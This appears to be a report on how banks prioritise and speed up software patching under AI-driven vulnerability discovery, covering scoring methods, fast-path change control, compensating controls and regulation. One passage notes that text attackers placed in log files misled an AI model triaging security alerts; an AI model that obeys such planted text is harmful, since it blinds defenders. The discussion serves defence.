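Most banks set patching deadlines by severity rather than order of arrival, such as 14 days for critical flaws, 30 for high ones and 90 for the rest. This used to fit the example bank's capacity. In 2025, 46% of CVE entries had a severity of 7 or more. If the bank's fixes followed the same pattern, 184 a month had a short deadline, which left room for 36 others. From July to October 2026 the share was 56%, or 224 a month, which exceeds the bank's capacity of 220, so it never reaches the other 176.

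The bank can clear the queue by raising capacity or by combining fixes into fewer jobs. Grouping the 400 fixes into 200 updates that staff can test together would be enough, but the changes would be larger and riskier. Otherwise the bank has to choose which fixes to leave out, and setting deadlines makes that choice harder to see.

The bank can be selective because attackers use only a small share of flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. That is five or six of the 400, but they are hard to recognise.

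### Four ways to choose

Researchers judge a method for choosing which flaws to patch first by two measures. Efficiency is the share of the selected flaws that attackers go on to use. Coverage is the share of the attacked flaws that the method selected. Selecting every flaw gives full coverage but very low efficiency.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | How an attacker reaches the flaw, how hard the attack is, what access it requires, and what damage it does | A severity score from 0 to 10 |
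| KEV catalogue | Reliable evidence of an attack | Listed or not listed |
| EPSS | The product, the type and age of the flaw, public exploit code, and records of past attacks | The chance of an attack in the next 30 days, updated daily |
| SSVC | Answers to a few questions about the flaw and the organisation's own systems | An action, such as "track" or "act" |

FIRST, the association of incident-response teams that publishes EPSS, tested two of these methods on the flaws that were public on 1 October 2023. Selecting every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more meant fixing 57.4% of all the flaws. This covered 82.2% of the flaws that attackers used in the following 30 days, but attackers used only 3.96% of the flaws selected. Selecting flaws that EPSS gave at least a 10% chance of being exploited meant fixing just 2.7% of all the flaws. This covered 63.2% of the flaws that attackers used, and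 attackers used 65.2% of the flaws selected.

EPSS therefore did nearly as much with a small fraction of the work. At the same rates, the example bank would pick about 11 fixes a month and have more than 200 slots left for others. But FIRST has an interest in the result, and the test included years of old flaws, many with a record of attacks. Predicting that attackers will keep using a flaw is easier than predicting which of this month's new flaws they will choose.

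The CVSS method has probably become less efficient since then. If 56% of new flaws score 7 or more and attackers use 1.4% of all flaws, efficiency can't exceed 2.5%, even if every attacked flaw scores that high. Scores also depend on who assigns them. The NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck as of 08/19/2026* (2026) shows that analysts at NIST, which runs the database, chose the same values as VulnCheck 81.6% of the time. In one case, NIST judged an attack easy to carry out that VulnCheck had judged hard.

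Every flaw in the KEV catalogue has been attacked, so its efficiency is high by design, but its coverage is poor. Garrity reports that VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 flaws that first came under attack in the first half of 2026, and only 12 of them were in the catalogue. Two of the missing flaws were in LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, which attackers broke into, collecting passwords and keys. A bank experimenting with such tools could easily have it installed.

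The catalogue is still useful for catching older flaws in the backlog, though banks often neglect this. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) reports that a third of the entries from the first nine months of 2026 concern flaws published in 2025 or earlier. A bank that sorts each patch only once, on arrival, will miss these, so banks have to compare their whole backlog with the catalogue every day.

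SSVC, short for Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is a decision tree that Carnegie Mellon University developed. Staff answer questions in a fixed order and follow the branches to an action. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a directive to US federal agencies issued in June, uses the same idea with four questions:

- Is the affected system exposed to the public?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalogue?
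- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give full control or only partial control?

The four answers produce 16 combinations, according to the security firm Tenable, whereas earlier rules gave every KEV flaw the same kind of deadline. CyberScoop reports that if all four answers point to danger, agencies have three days to fix the flaw and must check whether anyone has already broken in. Less dangerous combinations get more time. CISA publishes the answers to every question except the first, which only the system's owner can answer.

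The directive is too new for a fair test of its coverage, because any slow attacks on the flaws that agencies postponed haven't happened yet. In a bank, a decision tree lets staff explain each decision to an auditor and treat the same flaw differently on an exposed server and an isolated one. But it depends on good answers, and a bank with an inventory as incomplete as Equifax's would not know which systems to mark as exposed.

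### When attacks begin on the day of disclosure

Suppose a vendor publishes the flaw in the bank's application servers on a Monday, attackers start using it that evening, and CISA lists it on Friday. The four methods give the bank its first warning at different times.

The CVSS score of 9.8 is usually available on Monday, but about 224 other fixes that month also have a severe score, so it doesn't put this fix first. The flaw isn't listed in the KEV catalogue until Friday. A three-day deadline starting on Friday expires the following Monday, a week after the attacks began. Such delays are common because CISA lists most of the catalogue's flaws after the day of publication.

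The EPSS score would probably start low, because on Monday the model has data only on the product and the type of flaw, with no exploit code, scanning tools or attack records. The score rises as these appear, but by then some organisations are already victims. The model was also trained on data from years when specialists needed weeks to build an exploit. If AI makes it easy to build exploits for kinds of flaws that attackers used to ignore, the scores will be too low until the model has been trained on enough of the new attacks.

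The decision tree works best here because the bank can answer three of the four questions without evidence of attacks. On Monday the bank already knows that 40 of its servers face the internet and that an attacker could automate the attack and gain full control. It can start patching those 40 at once and move the other 360 up the queue if CISA lists the flaw.

According to Abbasi, organisations that consistently patch faster than average don't wait for the KEV listing. But in 2025 all organisations together fixed only 12.1% of cases before the listing, down from 16.6%, although the number of these early fixes rose by 30%.

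Bundled updates complicate all four methods because the bank has to rank each update as a whole. If an update fixes 100 flaws, each with an independent 1% chance of attack, the chance that attackers use at least one is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 63%. A bank that ranks the update by its highest EPSS score would treat it as a 1% risk.

### Chains of minor flaws

Ranking also fails when attackers combine flaws, which is called chaining. Imagine three flaws in a bank's website, with the CVSS scores that such flaws would typically get:

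1. An error page reveals staff usernames to anyone (5.3).
2. The password-reset form allows unlimited guesses, so an attacker who knows a username can take over the account (6.5).
3. Any logged-in user can read every customer's records (6.5).

If the bank fast-tracks only flaws that score 7 or higher, it postpones all three. Together they let a stranger read every customer's records without a password, and a single flaw that allowed this would score 7.5. The third flaw scores lower only because it requires a login, which an attacker can get through the first two.

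Attackers have always combined flaws, but finding ones that fit together took skill and patience. The example bank leaves 176 lower-scoring fixes uninstalled each month, so after six months it has 1,056 open flaws and about 557,000 possible pairs. Most pairs are useless to an attacker because the flaws sit on unrelated systems. No security team could check them all by hand, but an AI agent can try many more than a person can.

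Fixing any one link in an attack chain breaks the chain, so the bank can find and fix the links that many chains share, such as a weak login page or a server that connects the public website to the internal network, instead of installing every minor patch. Finding those links requires a map of which systems can reach which others, and severity scores don't include that information.

### What firms told the FCA

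Some UK financial firms have run into these problems. The FCA's September 2026 review, *Frontier AI cyber resilience*, summarises what firms said about using the most capable AI models to look for flaws in their own systems. It introduces no new rules.

Firms reported that models without enough context about the business produce many findings that are technically possible but hard to confirm or rank. Experts discard a substantial proportion of them. The real flaws that remained still put considerable pressure on the teams that fix them, on engineers and on change processes. These findings join vendors' patches in the queue, and the bank also has to write the fixes for its own software.

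Some firms began with small trials to learn where they got stuck confirming findings, who was responsible for each fix and whether their change process could absorb more work. Starting this way is sensible because a tool that finds 1,000 flaws does little for a bank that can fix only 220 a month in total. Several firms made a similar point about automated discovery in general.

Firms also told the FCA that models can combine lower-rated flaws into new attack paths. Several firms now rank flaws partly by how much disruption a whole attack path could cause. They also consider how easy each flaw is to exploit, which business services depend on the affected system and which other controls protect it.

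The review gives no numbers, so it can't show how common any of this is or whether the firms that changed their ranking did better. The accounts come from firms that chose to describe their work to their regulator, and those firms are probably ahead of the rest.

### Would better selection be enough?

Many security researchers think the surge in CVE entries has caused too much alarm. Only three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release had been attacked by the time Dontje wrote in October. She expects the surge to fade once AI has worked through the backlog of old code, although Lbath and colleagues see no sign of that yet. If the alarm is overdone, a bank should get better at picking the few dangerous flaws and worry less about how fast it patches overall.

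The number of attacked flaws is rising even though the percentage is low, because a share that stays near 1.4% while CVE entries double means twice as many attacked flaws. Other counts show smaller increases. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to the KEV catalogue by 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it gives for 2025. *Google* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to attackers quickly building exploits for selected high-risk flaws, not to a flood of new zero-days. Catalogues can also grow because more people report attacks.

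How much choosing the right patches helps, compared with patching faster, depends on when attacks begin. In VulnCheck's data for the first half of 2026, 23.4% of attacked flaws were attacked by the day of publication, 15.2% in the next 31 days, and 61.4% later. The estimates below assume that no patch is in time for the first group and that a 36-day process is in time only for the last. On those assumptions, the example bank, which installs 220 of 400 fixes, closes the following shares of attacked flaws in time.

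| How the bank picks its 220 fixes | With a 36-day process | Installing before any later attack |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 34% | 42% |
| With a method that finds 80% of the attacked flaws | 49% | 61% |

For the slow bank, better selection adds 15 points and full speed adds 8, so the researchers are right about the attacks of early 2026. If AI moves more attacks forward, so that half come in the first 31 days after publication, the slow bank that picks at random would close only 15% in time. Better selection alone would raise this to 21%, full speed alone to 42%, and both together to 61%.

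The 80% in the table is too high for a flaw published that morning, so choosing which patches cannot wait gets harder as attacks come sooner. The bank then has to rely on what it can establish before any attack, mainly which of its systems outsiders can reach and what those systems can reach in turn.

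## Installing fixes faster and protecting systems meanwhile

Once a bank has chosen the fixes that cannot wait, it needs a way to install them in hours while keeping the checks that prevent outages. The 36-day example suggests that this is possible, because for 22 of those days the patch is neither being tested nor running on the trial servers. Some fixes will still take days, and some flaws have no fix yet, so the bank also needs ways to protect systems that are still vulnerable.

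### A fast path that keeps control

A fast path is an emergency change that the bank has planned in advance, so staff follow a familiar routine instead of improvising. The table shows what happens to each step of the normal change process.

| Normal step | On the fast path | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the monthly cycle | Work starts as soon as a fix meets the trigger | Dropped |
| Find the affected machines | Software queries an inventory that updates itself | Automated |
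| Triage | Staff apply a written rule | Settled in advance |
| Confirm that the patch is genuine | Software checks the vendor's digital signature | Automated |
| Prepare the test environment | A script builds a fresh copy of the live system | Automated |
| Regression tests | A short set runs before installation and the full set during the rollout | Automated, partly moved to after installation |
| Change request | Software fills in the machines, test results and rollback plan, and staff write the rest later | Automated, partly moved to after installation |
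| Change advisory board | One named person approves, and the board reviews the change within a week | Moved to after installation |
| Maintenance window | Servers leave service a few at a time | Dropped where there are spare servers |
| Staged rollout | Each stage lasts hours instead of a week | Kept, with automated health checks |
| Verification scan | The scanner runs after each stage | Automated |

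The trigger for the fast path is a rule that staff can apply without a meeting. For example, it might cover any flaw that would give outsiders control of a system they can reach, without a password. The rule shouldn't depend on reports of attacks, which come too late. It also has to be narrow, because if all 224 severe fixes a month in the earlier example qualified, the fast path would have to handle more than seven a day. FS-ISAC's *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) recommends similar preset conditions for containing an attack, so that software can automatically isolate systems, block traffic and cancel stolen passwords.

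One named person approves the change, and a deputy covers nights and holidays. The approver can't be the person who prepared the change, so a second person checks it. The approver's authority covers only vendors' security fixes, on listed systems, with a rollback the team has practised. A manager who expects blame for an outage, but not for a delay, will tend to wait. According to FIN's *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance*, CMORG advises firms to deal with this in their risk appetite, the board's statement of how much risk it accepts. The statement should explicitly support rapid fixes and the trade-off with keeping services available.

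The short set of tests covers the functions whose failure customers would notice first, such as logging in and moving money. The full set takes longer and includes the overnight payments file. A useful automated test copies a sample of recent requests and sends them to both the old and the patched version. Staff then have to examine only the answers that differ, to see whether the fix or a fault caused the difference.

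### How long each stage should last

During a staged rollout, a health check compares patched and unpatched servers on measures such as failed requests and response times. The right length for the first stage depends on which faults the bank wants to catch.

Suppose the bank first patches two of its 40 internet-facing servers. Together they handle 20,000 requests an hour, of which 0.1%, or 20, normally fail. If the patch breaks one request in 100, another 200 fail every hour, and the health check can spot the problem within minutes. If the patch breaks one request in 10,000, only two more fail each hour, and ordinary variation hides them. They stand out clearly, at three standard deviations above normal, only after n requests, where:

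0.0001·n = 3·√(0.001·n), so n = 900,000

That takes 45 hours on two servers but a little over two hours on all 40, and in both cases the fault has broken about 90 requests by then. A long first stage therefore does little to limit the harm from rare faults. The first stage mainly limits the harm from severe faults, which show up quickly, so an hour or two is often enough before the bank patches more servers.

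This reasoning has exceptions. Some faults appear only at a certain time, such as during the overnight run, and some corrupt records without making any request fail. Once all 40 servers have the patch, the bank must also compare them with figures from earlier days, since no unpatched servers remain, and those figures are less reliable because traffic varies.

### Automatic rollback and later review

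If failures pass a set limit, software automatically takes the patched servers out of service and restores the old version. This limits the damage but reopens the vulnerability, so any temporary protection has to stay in place until a patched version works. An attacker who can make the patched servers fail might also trigger a rollback, so after the first automatic rollback a person should decide whether to try the patch again, switch the system off or rely on other protection. Rollback may not work if the patch changes the database format, so such a patch needs a slower process.

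The board later reviews the results of the full tests, the scan of every server and the reason for using the fast path. If project teams have been describing ordinary releases as security fixes, the board can tighten the conditions for using the fast path.

### Hot patching

Hot patching corrects a program in memory while it runs, which avoids the restart that an ordinary patch needs. Typically, a tool loads a corrected version of the faulty function (a small named part of the program). It then places a jump at the start of the old version, so every later call goes to the corrected one. The tool has to wait until no task is in the middle of the old function, or switch tasks to the corrected version one at a time.

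Hot patching works well for a fix that adds a missing check, but badly for one that changes how the program arranges its data, because the data already in memory still has the old arrangement. The correction also disappears at the next restart unless the bank has updated the files on disk. Vendors have to build hot patches specially, and many don't. Microsoft designed its version for Windows Server to still need one restart a quarter.

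In the 36-day example, hot patching would remove the two-day wait for the first weekend and perhaps part of the following week, but it wouldn't shorten the 27 days before that wait. Hot patches still need testing, because a faulty one can crash a server like any other patch.

### Automatic updates

Automatic updates install unless someone stops them, instead of waiting for approval as updates usually do. The main measurement comes from a 2015 study of programs on 8.4 million computers, cited by Lbath and colleagues. Silent updates, which install without asking the user, patched half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

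That is an improvement but still slow compared with attackers. If machines receive the patch at a steady rate, silent updates reach about 12% of them by day 5 and manual updates about 8%. The study covered desktop programs such as browsers and document readers, so it is weak evidence about a bank's servers. It was also observational, so the programs with silent updates may have differed from the others in ways that affected the result.

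Patching slows down for the last machines. Lbath and colleagues cite another study that found a patch for such programs can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. At a steady rate, even the 41-day figure would imply reaching 90% in only about four and a half months. Some machines are probably switched off, broken or missing from the inventory, and automatic updates don't fix that.

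Updates that go straight from a vendor to every machine also bypass the bank's own checks, as CrowdStrike's did in 2024. A bank can avoid this by running its own update server, which releases each vendor update to 1% of machines, then 10%, then the rest, stopping if a health check fails. This suits staff laptops best, because a faulty laptop inconveniences only one employee.

Automation also helps banks update the open-source components in their own applications. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which projects accepted 65% of automatically proposed security updates, and 3% broke the build, the step that assembles the program. A broken build doesn't harm customers because it happens before anyone installs the update.

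### Planned downtime

If a system has no spare, the bank can take it offline for an hour on a weeknight instead of waiting for the next maintenance window. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the Institute of International Finance argues that planned downtime is a sign of responsible security rather than operational failure. The institute's members would benefit if supervisors and customers agreed, but the expected-cost formula also supports the argument.

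If a breach would cost $100 million and the chance of a successful attack is 0.002 per day, each day of waiting to patch costs an expected $200,000. If a patch is ready on Monday and the next maintenance window is on Sunday, waiting costs $1.2 million, so closing for an hour on a weeknight is cheaper unless the closure costs more than that. At a daily chance of 0.0002, the same wait costs $120,000, and for many systems the bank would do better to wait. Card networks can approve some payments on a bank's behalf during a closure, which reduces its cost.

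### When there is no patch to install

In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the end of the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep it secret while developers prepare a fix. Customers had no fix to install yet. A bank is in a similar position when a patch fails its tests or a supplier hasn't finished one.

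The quickest response is usually to block the attack at a web application firewall. The security team writes a rule that matches what the malicious requests have in common. The rule can also reject requests from real customers, so it needs its own staged rollout.

Attackers can evade such rules by changing how a request looks without changing its effect. During the Log4Shell emergency, many rules checked for a particular word that the attack required. Attackers split the word into fragments that the firewall didn't recognise but Log4j put back together. An attacker can also pad a request so that the malicious part comes after the portion the firewall reads.

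If each variation of an attack has a 10% chance of passing the filter, an attacker who tries 20 independent variations has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. AI makes variations easy to produce, so a bank should treat a filter as a way to gain hours or days. It should also watch the blocked requests closely, since a run of near misses suggests that someone is working on a way past the rule.

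A stronger measure is to restrict access by turning off the vulnerable feature or putting the affected page behind a staff login. If customers need the vulnerable service, the bank can isolate its server so that it can contact only the systems it requires. This doesn't prevent a break-in, but it limits what the attacker can reach. As a last resort, the bank can switch the system off, which is more practical for a dispute portal than for a payments system.

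There is less evidence for these measures than their popularity suggests. Lbath and colleagues graded the published evidence for 15 responses to AI-driven attacks. A weak grade mostly means that no independent researchers have measured the effect on real software, not that the measure fails.

| Measure | Grade | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Removing code that attackers could reach | Moderate | Tailoring the Linux kernel to its use removed 50% to 85% of what attackers could target |
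| Separating parts of a system | Moderate | Chrome ran each website in its own process, and reports of one kind of flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
| Giving users and programs only the access they need | Weak | Practitioners' advice |
| Isolating systems that can't be patched | Weak | Government guidance |
| Detecting and handling intrusions with AI | Weak | One vendor's report that 80% of its alerts were correct over 120 days |

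None of the 15 has been tested against AI-driven attackers. Isolation probably holds up better than filtering, because an attacker can't open a blocked connection by rewriting a request.

### Looking for intruders

Neither blocking an attack nor installing a patch removes someone who is already inside. A search for intruders has to go back to the first day an attacker could have used the flaw, which for Citrix Bleed was more than a month before the patch.

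Before restarting a server, staff copy its memory, because a restart can erase the only trace of an intruder. They look for new accounts, changed files, unfamiliar programs and connections to unusual addresses. They also end open sessions and replace any passwords or keys stored on the machine. If they find signs of a break-in, rebuilding the server from a clean copy is safer than removing what the intruder changed.

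FS-ISAC recommends using AI to sort security alerts at machine speed. The number of alerts may make this unavoidable, but the published results are mixed. In one scenario that Lbath and colleagues cite, AI missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that came from real attacks. In another study, text that attackers had put in log files misled the model reading them. The vendor's 80% figure is the share of alerts that were correct and leaves out attacks that raised none, so it doesn't settle whether AI is reliable enough.

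### Exceptions that become permanent

A compensating control reduces the pressure to patch, so a bank can put the patch off indefinitely. The ticket moves down the queue, the person who wrote the firewall rule changes jobs, and someone deletes the rule during a later network project because nobody remembers its purpose.

Suppose a bank grants ten patching exceptions at the start of each month, never closes any, and protects each unpatched flaw with a control that has a 1% chance per month of failing without anyone noticing. At the end of the year the bank has 120 exceptions, and about seven or eight of the flaws are exposed while its records show them as protected.

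FS-ISAC advises firms to end long-standing exceptions wherever a patch exists, and not to assume that compensating controls are enough. A bank can give every exception an owner and an expiry date, after which only a more senior manager can renew it. It can also test each control automatically, for instance by sending a harmless request that the firewall should block.

### A web server and a mainframe, hour by hour

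The consultancy Deloitte suggests separate processes for different systems. Low-risk changes go through automatically, changes to ordinary applications need a person's approval before going live, and people lead the work on old or critical systems. Deloitte's example targets for fixing the most urgent flaws are 24 to 48 hours on exposed systems and seven days on non-critical ones. These are suggestions, not measurements of what banks achieve.

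This invented example applies the idea to a flaw in a component that reads incoming messages. The component runs on a bank's 40 internet-facing servers and on the mainframe that holds its accounts. The vendor releases fixes for both at 9 a.m. on Monday. The hours are assumptions about a bank that has prepared well.

| Step | Hours for the 40 servers | Hours for the mainframe |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the trigger and find the machines | 1 | 1 |
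| Build a test copy and install the patch there | 1 | 24 |
| Run regression tests | 3 | 72 |
| Practise undoing the patch | 0 (done in advance) | 6 |
| Get approval | 1 | 1 |
| Wait for a planned closure | 0 | 33 |
| Install | 7 | 4 |
| Verify | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | **14** | **143** |

The bank finishes patching the servers at 11 p.m. on Monday. Installation takes seven hours, with two hours for the first two servers, two for the next eight, and three for the remaining 30. While the tests run, the security team adds a firewall rule by noon and starts looking for intruders.

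Staff finish patching the mainframe at 8 a.m. on Sunday. A single machine has no trial group, so the tests have to find the faults that a staged rollout would reveal, including those in the overnight and month-end runs. Some banks run their mainframe as a cluster whose parts can restart one at a time, so they don't have to wait for a closure. To protect the mainframe until it is patched, network staff restrict it to a short list of permitted connections by 2 p.m. on Monday. This takes four hours because a mistake could cut off the cash machines.

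If the daily chance of attack is 0.002 for exposed systems and 0.0002 for internal ones, as assumed earlier, 14 hours of exposure on the servers adds about $117,000 to the expected breach loss, and 143 hours on the mainframe adds about $119,000. A breach of the mainframe would probably cost more than the $100 million assumed for both, so the connection limits are more valuable there.

The 14 hours also depend on being able to roll a patch back quickly. Without that, even when testing is fast, the earlier formula gives a best wait of 1.6 days for exposed servers, which is longer than the fast path takes. A bank that can't roll back quickly should therefore test patches for longer, even on exposed servers.

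Now suppose someone publishes a working exploit on Wednesday evening. The servers have been safe for two days, but the mainframe tests are only half finished. If the connection limits are working, the bank can let the tests run. If staff find that an ordinary office computer can still reach the mainframe, it may be better to take the mainframe offline that night and install the half-tested patch. The approver needs the authority to decide this without waiting for the board.

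### Comparing the industry guidance

Two industry bodies published advice on these questions, FS-ISAC in an advisory on 19 April 2026 and CMORG in guidance on 4 June. CMORG's co-chairs come from the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance, but its guidance is voluntary.

| Question | FS-ISAC, April | CMORG, June |
|---|---|---|
| How fast? | Deadlines in days instead of weeks | Days instead of weeks, and in some cases hours |
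| What comes first? | External systems, then internal ones | Targets based on risk |
| How should testing and change control adapt? | Automated tests for every change, and automated decisions on priority | Emergency routes agreed in advance, and repair work aligned with change management |
| When are compensating controls acceptable? | Not as a lasting substitute for an available patch | When immediate patching isn't possible |
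| What about outages? | Plans for containing an attack may include disrupting services | Rapid patching balanced against the availability of services |
| What about suppliers? | Join programmes that give early access to fixes | Strengthen contracts and plan for coordinated patching across firms |

The CMORG and FS-ISAC guidance mostly agrees. Their advice on compensating controls sounds different because CMORG's covers the days before a bank can install a patch, while FS-ISAC's covers exceptions that last longer. A&O Shearman describes the CMORG guidance as a baseline that should change as AI develops.

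FS-ISAC's advice to assume that attackers are using, or about to use, every vulnerability is harder to follow. A bank that can install only 220 of 400 fixes a month gains nothing from marking all 400 as urgent. The advice makes more sense as a reason to fix exposed systems first, without waiting for a known attack, which FS-ISAC also recommends. Fixing known flaws before working on non-critical upgrades and product launches, as FS-ISAC proposes, would free some of the staff needed. HSBC's December pause on other changes has much the same effect.

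FS-ISAC also wants a controlled delay before firms adopt new open-source software. The delay conflicts with fast patching only if it applies to security fixes too, so a bank needs to exempt them.

### What banks did in 2026

The claim that banks cut patching from weeks to days comes from Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (12 May 2026). Reuters attributed it to one unnamed person with knowledge of the findings, who said that banks were "in some cases" taking days to fix flaws that might previously have waited weeks. This describes some repairs at some large banks, not the speed of patching across the sector.

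The same person said that Mythos was finding several hundred to thousands of flaws of low to moderate severity, which banks had to fix. Only a handful of the largest banks had access at the time. They were passing information to smaller banks, for which the model's price and computing needs were obstacles. Two sources expected banks to take systems offline more often.

Reports differ on how much Bank of America spent fixing software flaws with the help of 1,000 contractors. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Bank of America had to hire 1,000 contractors to patch software flaws*, reported more than $100 million, while Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) reported hundreds of millions of dollars in added expenses in the third quarter.

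If the work cost $200 million, it paid for itself only if it removed about a one-in-three chance of a loss as large as Equifax's minimum settlement of $575 million. That would be a large reduction in risk, but a breach at a bank of that size could cost far more, and the repairs stay useful after the quarter ends. The bank's outage in November suggests that the extra people did not remove the risk of bad changes.

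FIS, which sells software to banks, is moving to monthly security patches and more than doubling its cybersecurity spending, according to *FIS rolls out monthly security patches as Mythos exposes hidden flaws* (Wong, 2026). A known release date lets a bank reserve test staff and a closure in advance. But a fix that FIS finishes on a random day waits about 15 days on average for the next release, and the bank's own fast path cannot shorten that wait. Some UK firms told the FCA that they now ask suppliers how they confirm flaws and inform customers, and whether they can repair flaws quickly.

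### AI that writes and checks patches

A bank usually can't rewrite a vendor's closed-source program, so AI-written patches matter mainly for its own applications and the open-source components inside them. They also reach the bank through vendors that use AI to write fixes.

AI-written fixes look strong in some settings. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. Linux maintainers accepted every fix that another agent, PortGPT, adapted for older versions of the kernel and submitted. Such adapted fixes would help a bank that can't move to the newest version. In a separate programme, maintainers accepted 69% of the patches. In a test on real flaws, the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash fixed 80%, compared with 81% to 84% for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank could run such a model on its own machines and keep its code private.

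The lowest failure rate comes from OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for the company's partners. OpenAI reports that 0.53% of the system's fixes were rolled back. Fixes are rolled back when they cause trouble, but a patch that fails to close the security hole may cause none, so the figure could miss the most dangerous failures. 1Password found that only 26.0% of AI-written patches for deliberately hard flaws were fully sound.

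Checking patches is the least measured of the tasks that Lbath and colleagues reviewed. In one test, an AI judge agreed with a careful human reader on 85% of patches. If that rate holds equally for good and bad patches, and 10 of every 100 patches are bad, the judge would accept 78, including one or two bad ones, and reject 22, including 13 or 14 good ones. Only about 2% of the accepted patches would be bad, but staff would have to examine the rejected ones, which are mostly good. An AI judge could help most by ordering the queue for human reviewers.

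Deloitte recommends using AI in testing to confirm patches sooner and find conflicts before installation. For an old application with few regression tests, a bank could have a model write more, then run them as ordinary code. The model's mistakes would appear as failed or missing tests, which staff can inspect, and the model wouldn't need access to the live system.

Letting an agent install patches is riskier. Firms told the FCA that they limit the permissions of the models they use for security work and require human approval for higher-risk actions. To these safeguards, Crisanto and colleagues add activity logs and a reliable way to stop an agent or hand control back to a person.

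## What regulators require on patching and on change

Regulators require banks to patch promptly and to manage changes carefully, so a bank that can patch its exposed servers in 14 hours still has to show its supervisors that it controls its changes. Regulators mostly let each bank decide how many days "promptly" means and what to do when the two duties conflict.

### The binding rules

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. (It is unrelated to the DevOps research programme with the same initials.) Its detailed patching rules are in a technical standard, Delegated Regulation 2024/1774. Firms must scan the systems behind their critical functions for vulnerabilities at least weekly, test and install patches, and have an emergency patching procedure. They must also set their own deadlines for installing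 patches and escalate any they miss. The standard sets no maximum, so a firm could allow itself 60 days for a serious flaw without breaking a fixed limit, though its supervisor could object that the deadline ignores the risk.

The same standard covers change management. Firms must test changes, plan how to undo them, and keep the people who approve a change independent of those who request it or carry it out. They may make emergency changes with adequate safeguards, but must document, assess and approve them afterwards.

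Part 500, the cybersecurity rule of New York's Department of Financial Services, was amended in 2023 to require firms to fix vulnerabilities in a "timely" way, giving priority to the riskiest. Firms must also scan their systems promptly after any material change. Since November 2025 they have needed a complete inventory that names an owner for each system. Equifax lacked such an inventory. Every year the firm's most senior executive and its security chief sign a statement that the firm materially complied, or an admission that it didn't. Part 500 has no separate procedure for approving changes.

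The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) covers companies that store or handle card data. Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard impose it by contract, not by law, largely through the banks that process merchants' payments. Under version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, companies have one month from release to install patches for critical flaws and set their own deadlines for the rest. Each company ranks its own flaws, so it has some influence over which ones count as critical. For each change, companies must document approval, test that it doesn't weaken security, and have a way to return to a secure state. The required test doesn't cover whether payments still work, because the standard is meant to protect card data.

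The US government sets the strictest deadlines, but only for its own civilian agencies. In June, CISA (2026) replaced two older directives with the one that bases deadlines on four questions about each flaw. One of the older directives allowed 15 days for critical flaws on internet-facing systems. The new one allows three days for the most dangerous combination of answers and, according to the email security company Paubox, two weeks or two months for less dangerous ones. CyberScoop reports that agencies have 180 days to start meeting these deadlines, which gives them until 7 December 2026.

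| Rule | Deadline | Testing and approval | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA and its technical standard | Each firm sets its own | Firms test changes, and someone independent approves them | Firms may assess and approve the change afterwards |
| New York's Part 500 | "Timely", according to risk | Firms scan after material changes; no approval procedure | No special provision |
| PCI DSS 4.0.1 | One month for critical flaws | Companies test the effect on security and document the approval | No exemption, but a compensating control may be acceptable |
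| CISA's directive to federal agencies | Three days, two weeks or two months | A separate NIST catalogue requires agencies to test patches for side effects before installing them | The three-day limit, plus a search for intruders |

These rules give very different results for the earlier example bank, with its 36-day average. Most of its 400 servers get a patch 21 to 51 days after release. If they handle card data, a critical patch meets a 30-day limit only when the vendor releases it nine days or less before the next cycle, which happens about 30% of the time. Every patch would miss a two-week deadline but meet a two-month one. Under DORA, the bank could comply by setting a 51-day limit and justifying it. Under Part 500, a supervisor would have to judge whether 36 days is timely, and it is plainly too slow for an exposed server that attackers are already targeting.

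### Do the rules make banks slow?

None of the four rules requires a minimum testing period, a weekly change advisory board or a ban on changes in December, all of which banks chose themselves.

The 14-hour route also seems to fit the strictest change rules. It keeps testing, independent approval and a later review, much as DORA's standard requires for an emergency change. A supervisor might question running the full regression tests during the rollout instead of before it, so a bank should record why it accepts this for urgent patches. DORA is stricter for clearing houses and securities depositories, which must assess critical systems for vulnerabilities before every deployment.

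A bank's own procedures can become nearly as binding as the law. DORA requires documented procedures, and auditors check whether staff follow them. If a bank's policy sends every significant change to the weekly change board, an auditor will criticise a patch that skipped it, even though no regulator required the board's review. Staff then remember the criticism as a regulatory obstacle to fast patching. The bank can usually remove the obstacle by rewriting its policy, which takes a decision by senior managers and perhaps a conversation with the supervisor.

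Supervision can also slow patching by using up specialists' time. AFME, the trade body for Europe's wholesale banks, asked the ECB to postpone on-site inspections and the simulated attacks that DORA requires, and to cancel an annual questionnaire on IT risk. AFME argued that this work takes up the time of the people who fix vulnerabilities. Banks have an interest in fewer inspections, but the ECB accepted part of the argument. It moved the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider other changes case by case.

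A fixed deadline can cause delay too. If the rule allows a month and the bank measures its staff on compliance, a patch installed on day 29 counts as a success, although attackers may have had a working exploit since day 5. But if the deadline is very short, organisations may miss it. SecurityWeek notes that CISA's previous directive on known exploited flaws didn't penalise agencies that missed its deadlines.

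### What supervisors asked for in 2026

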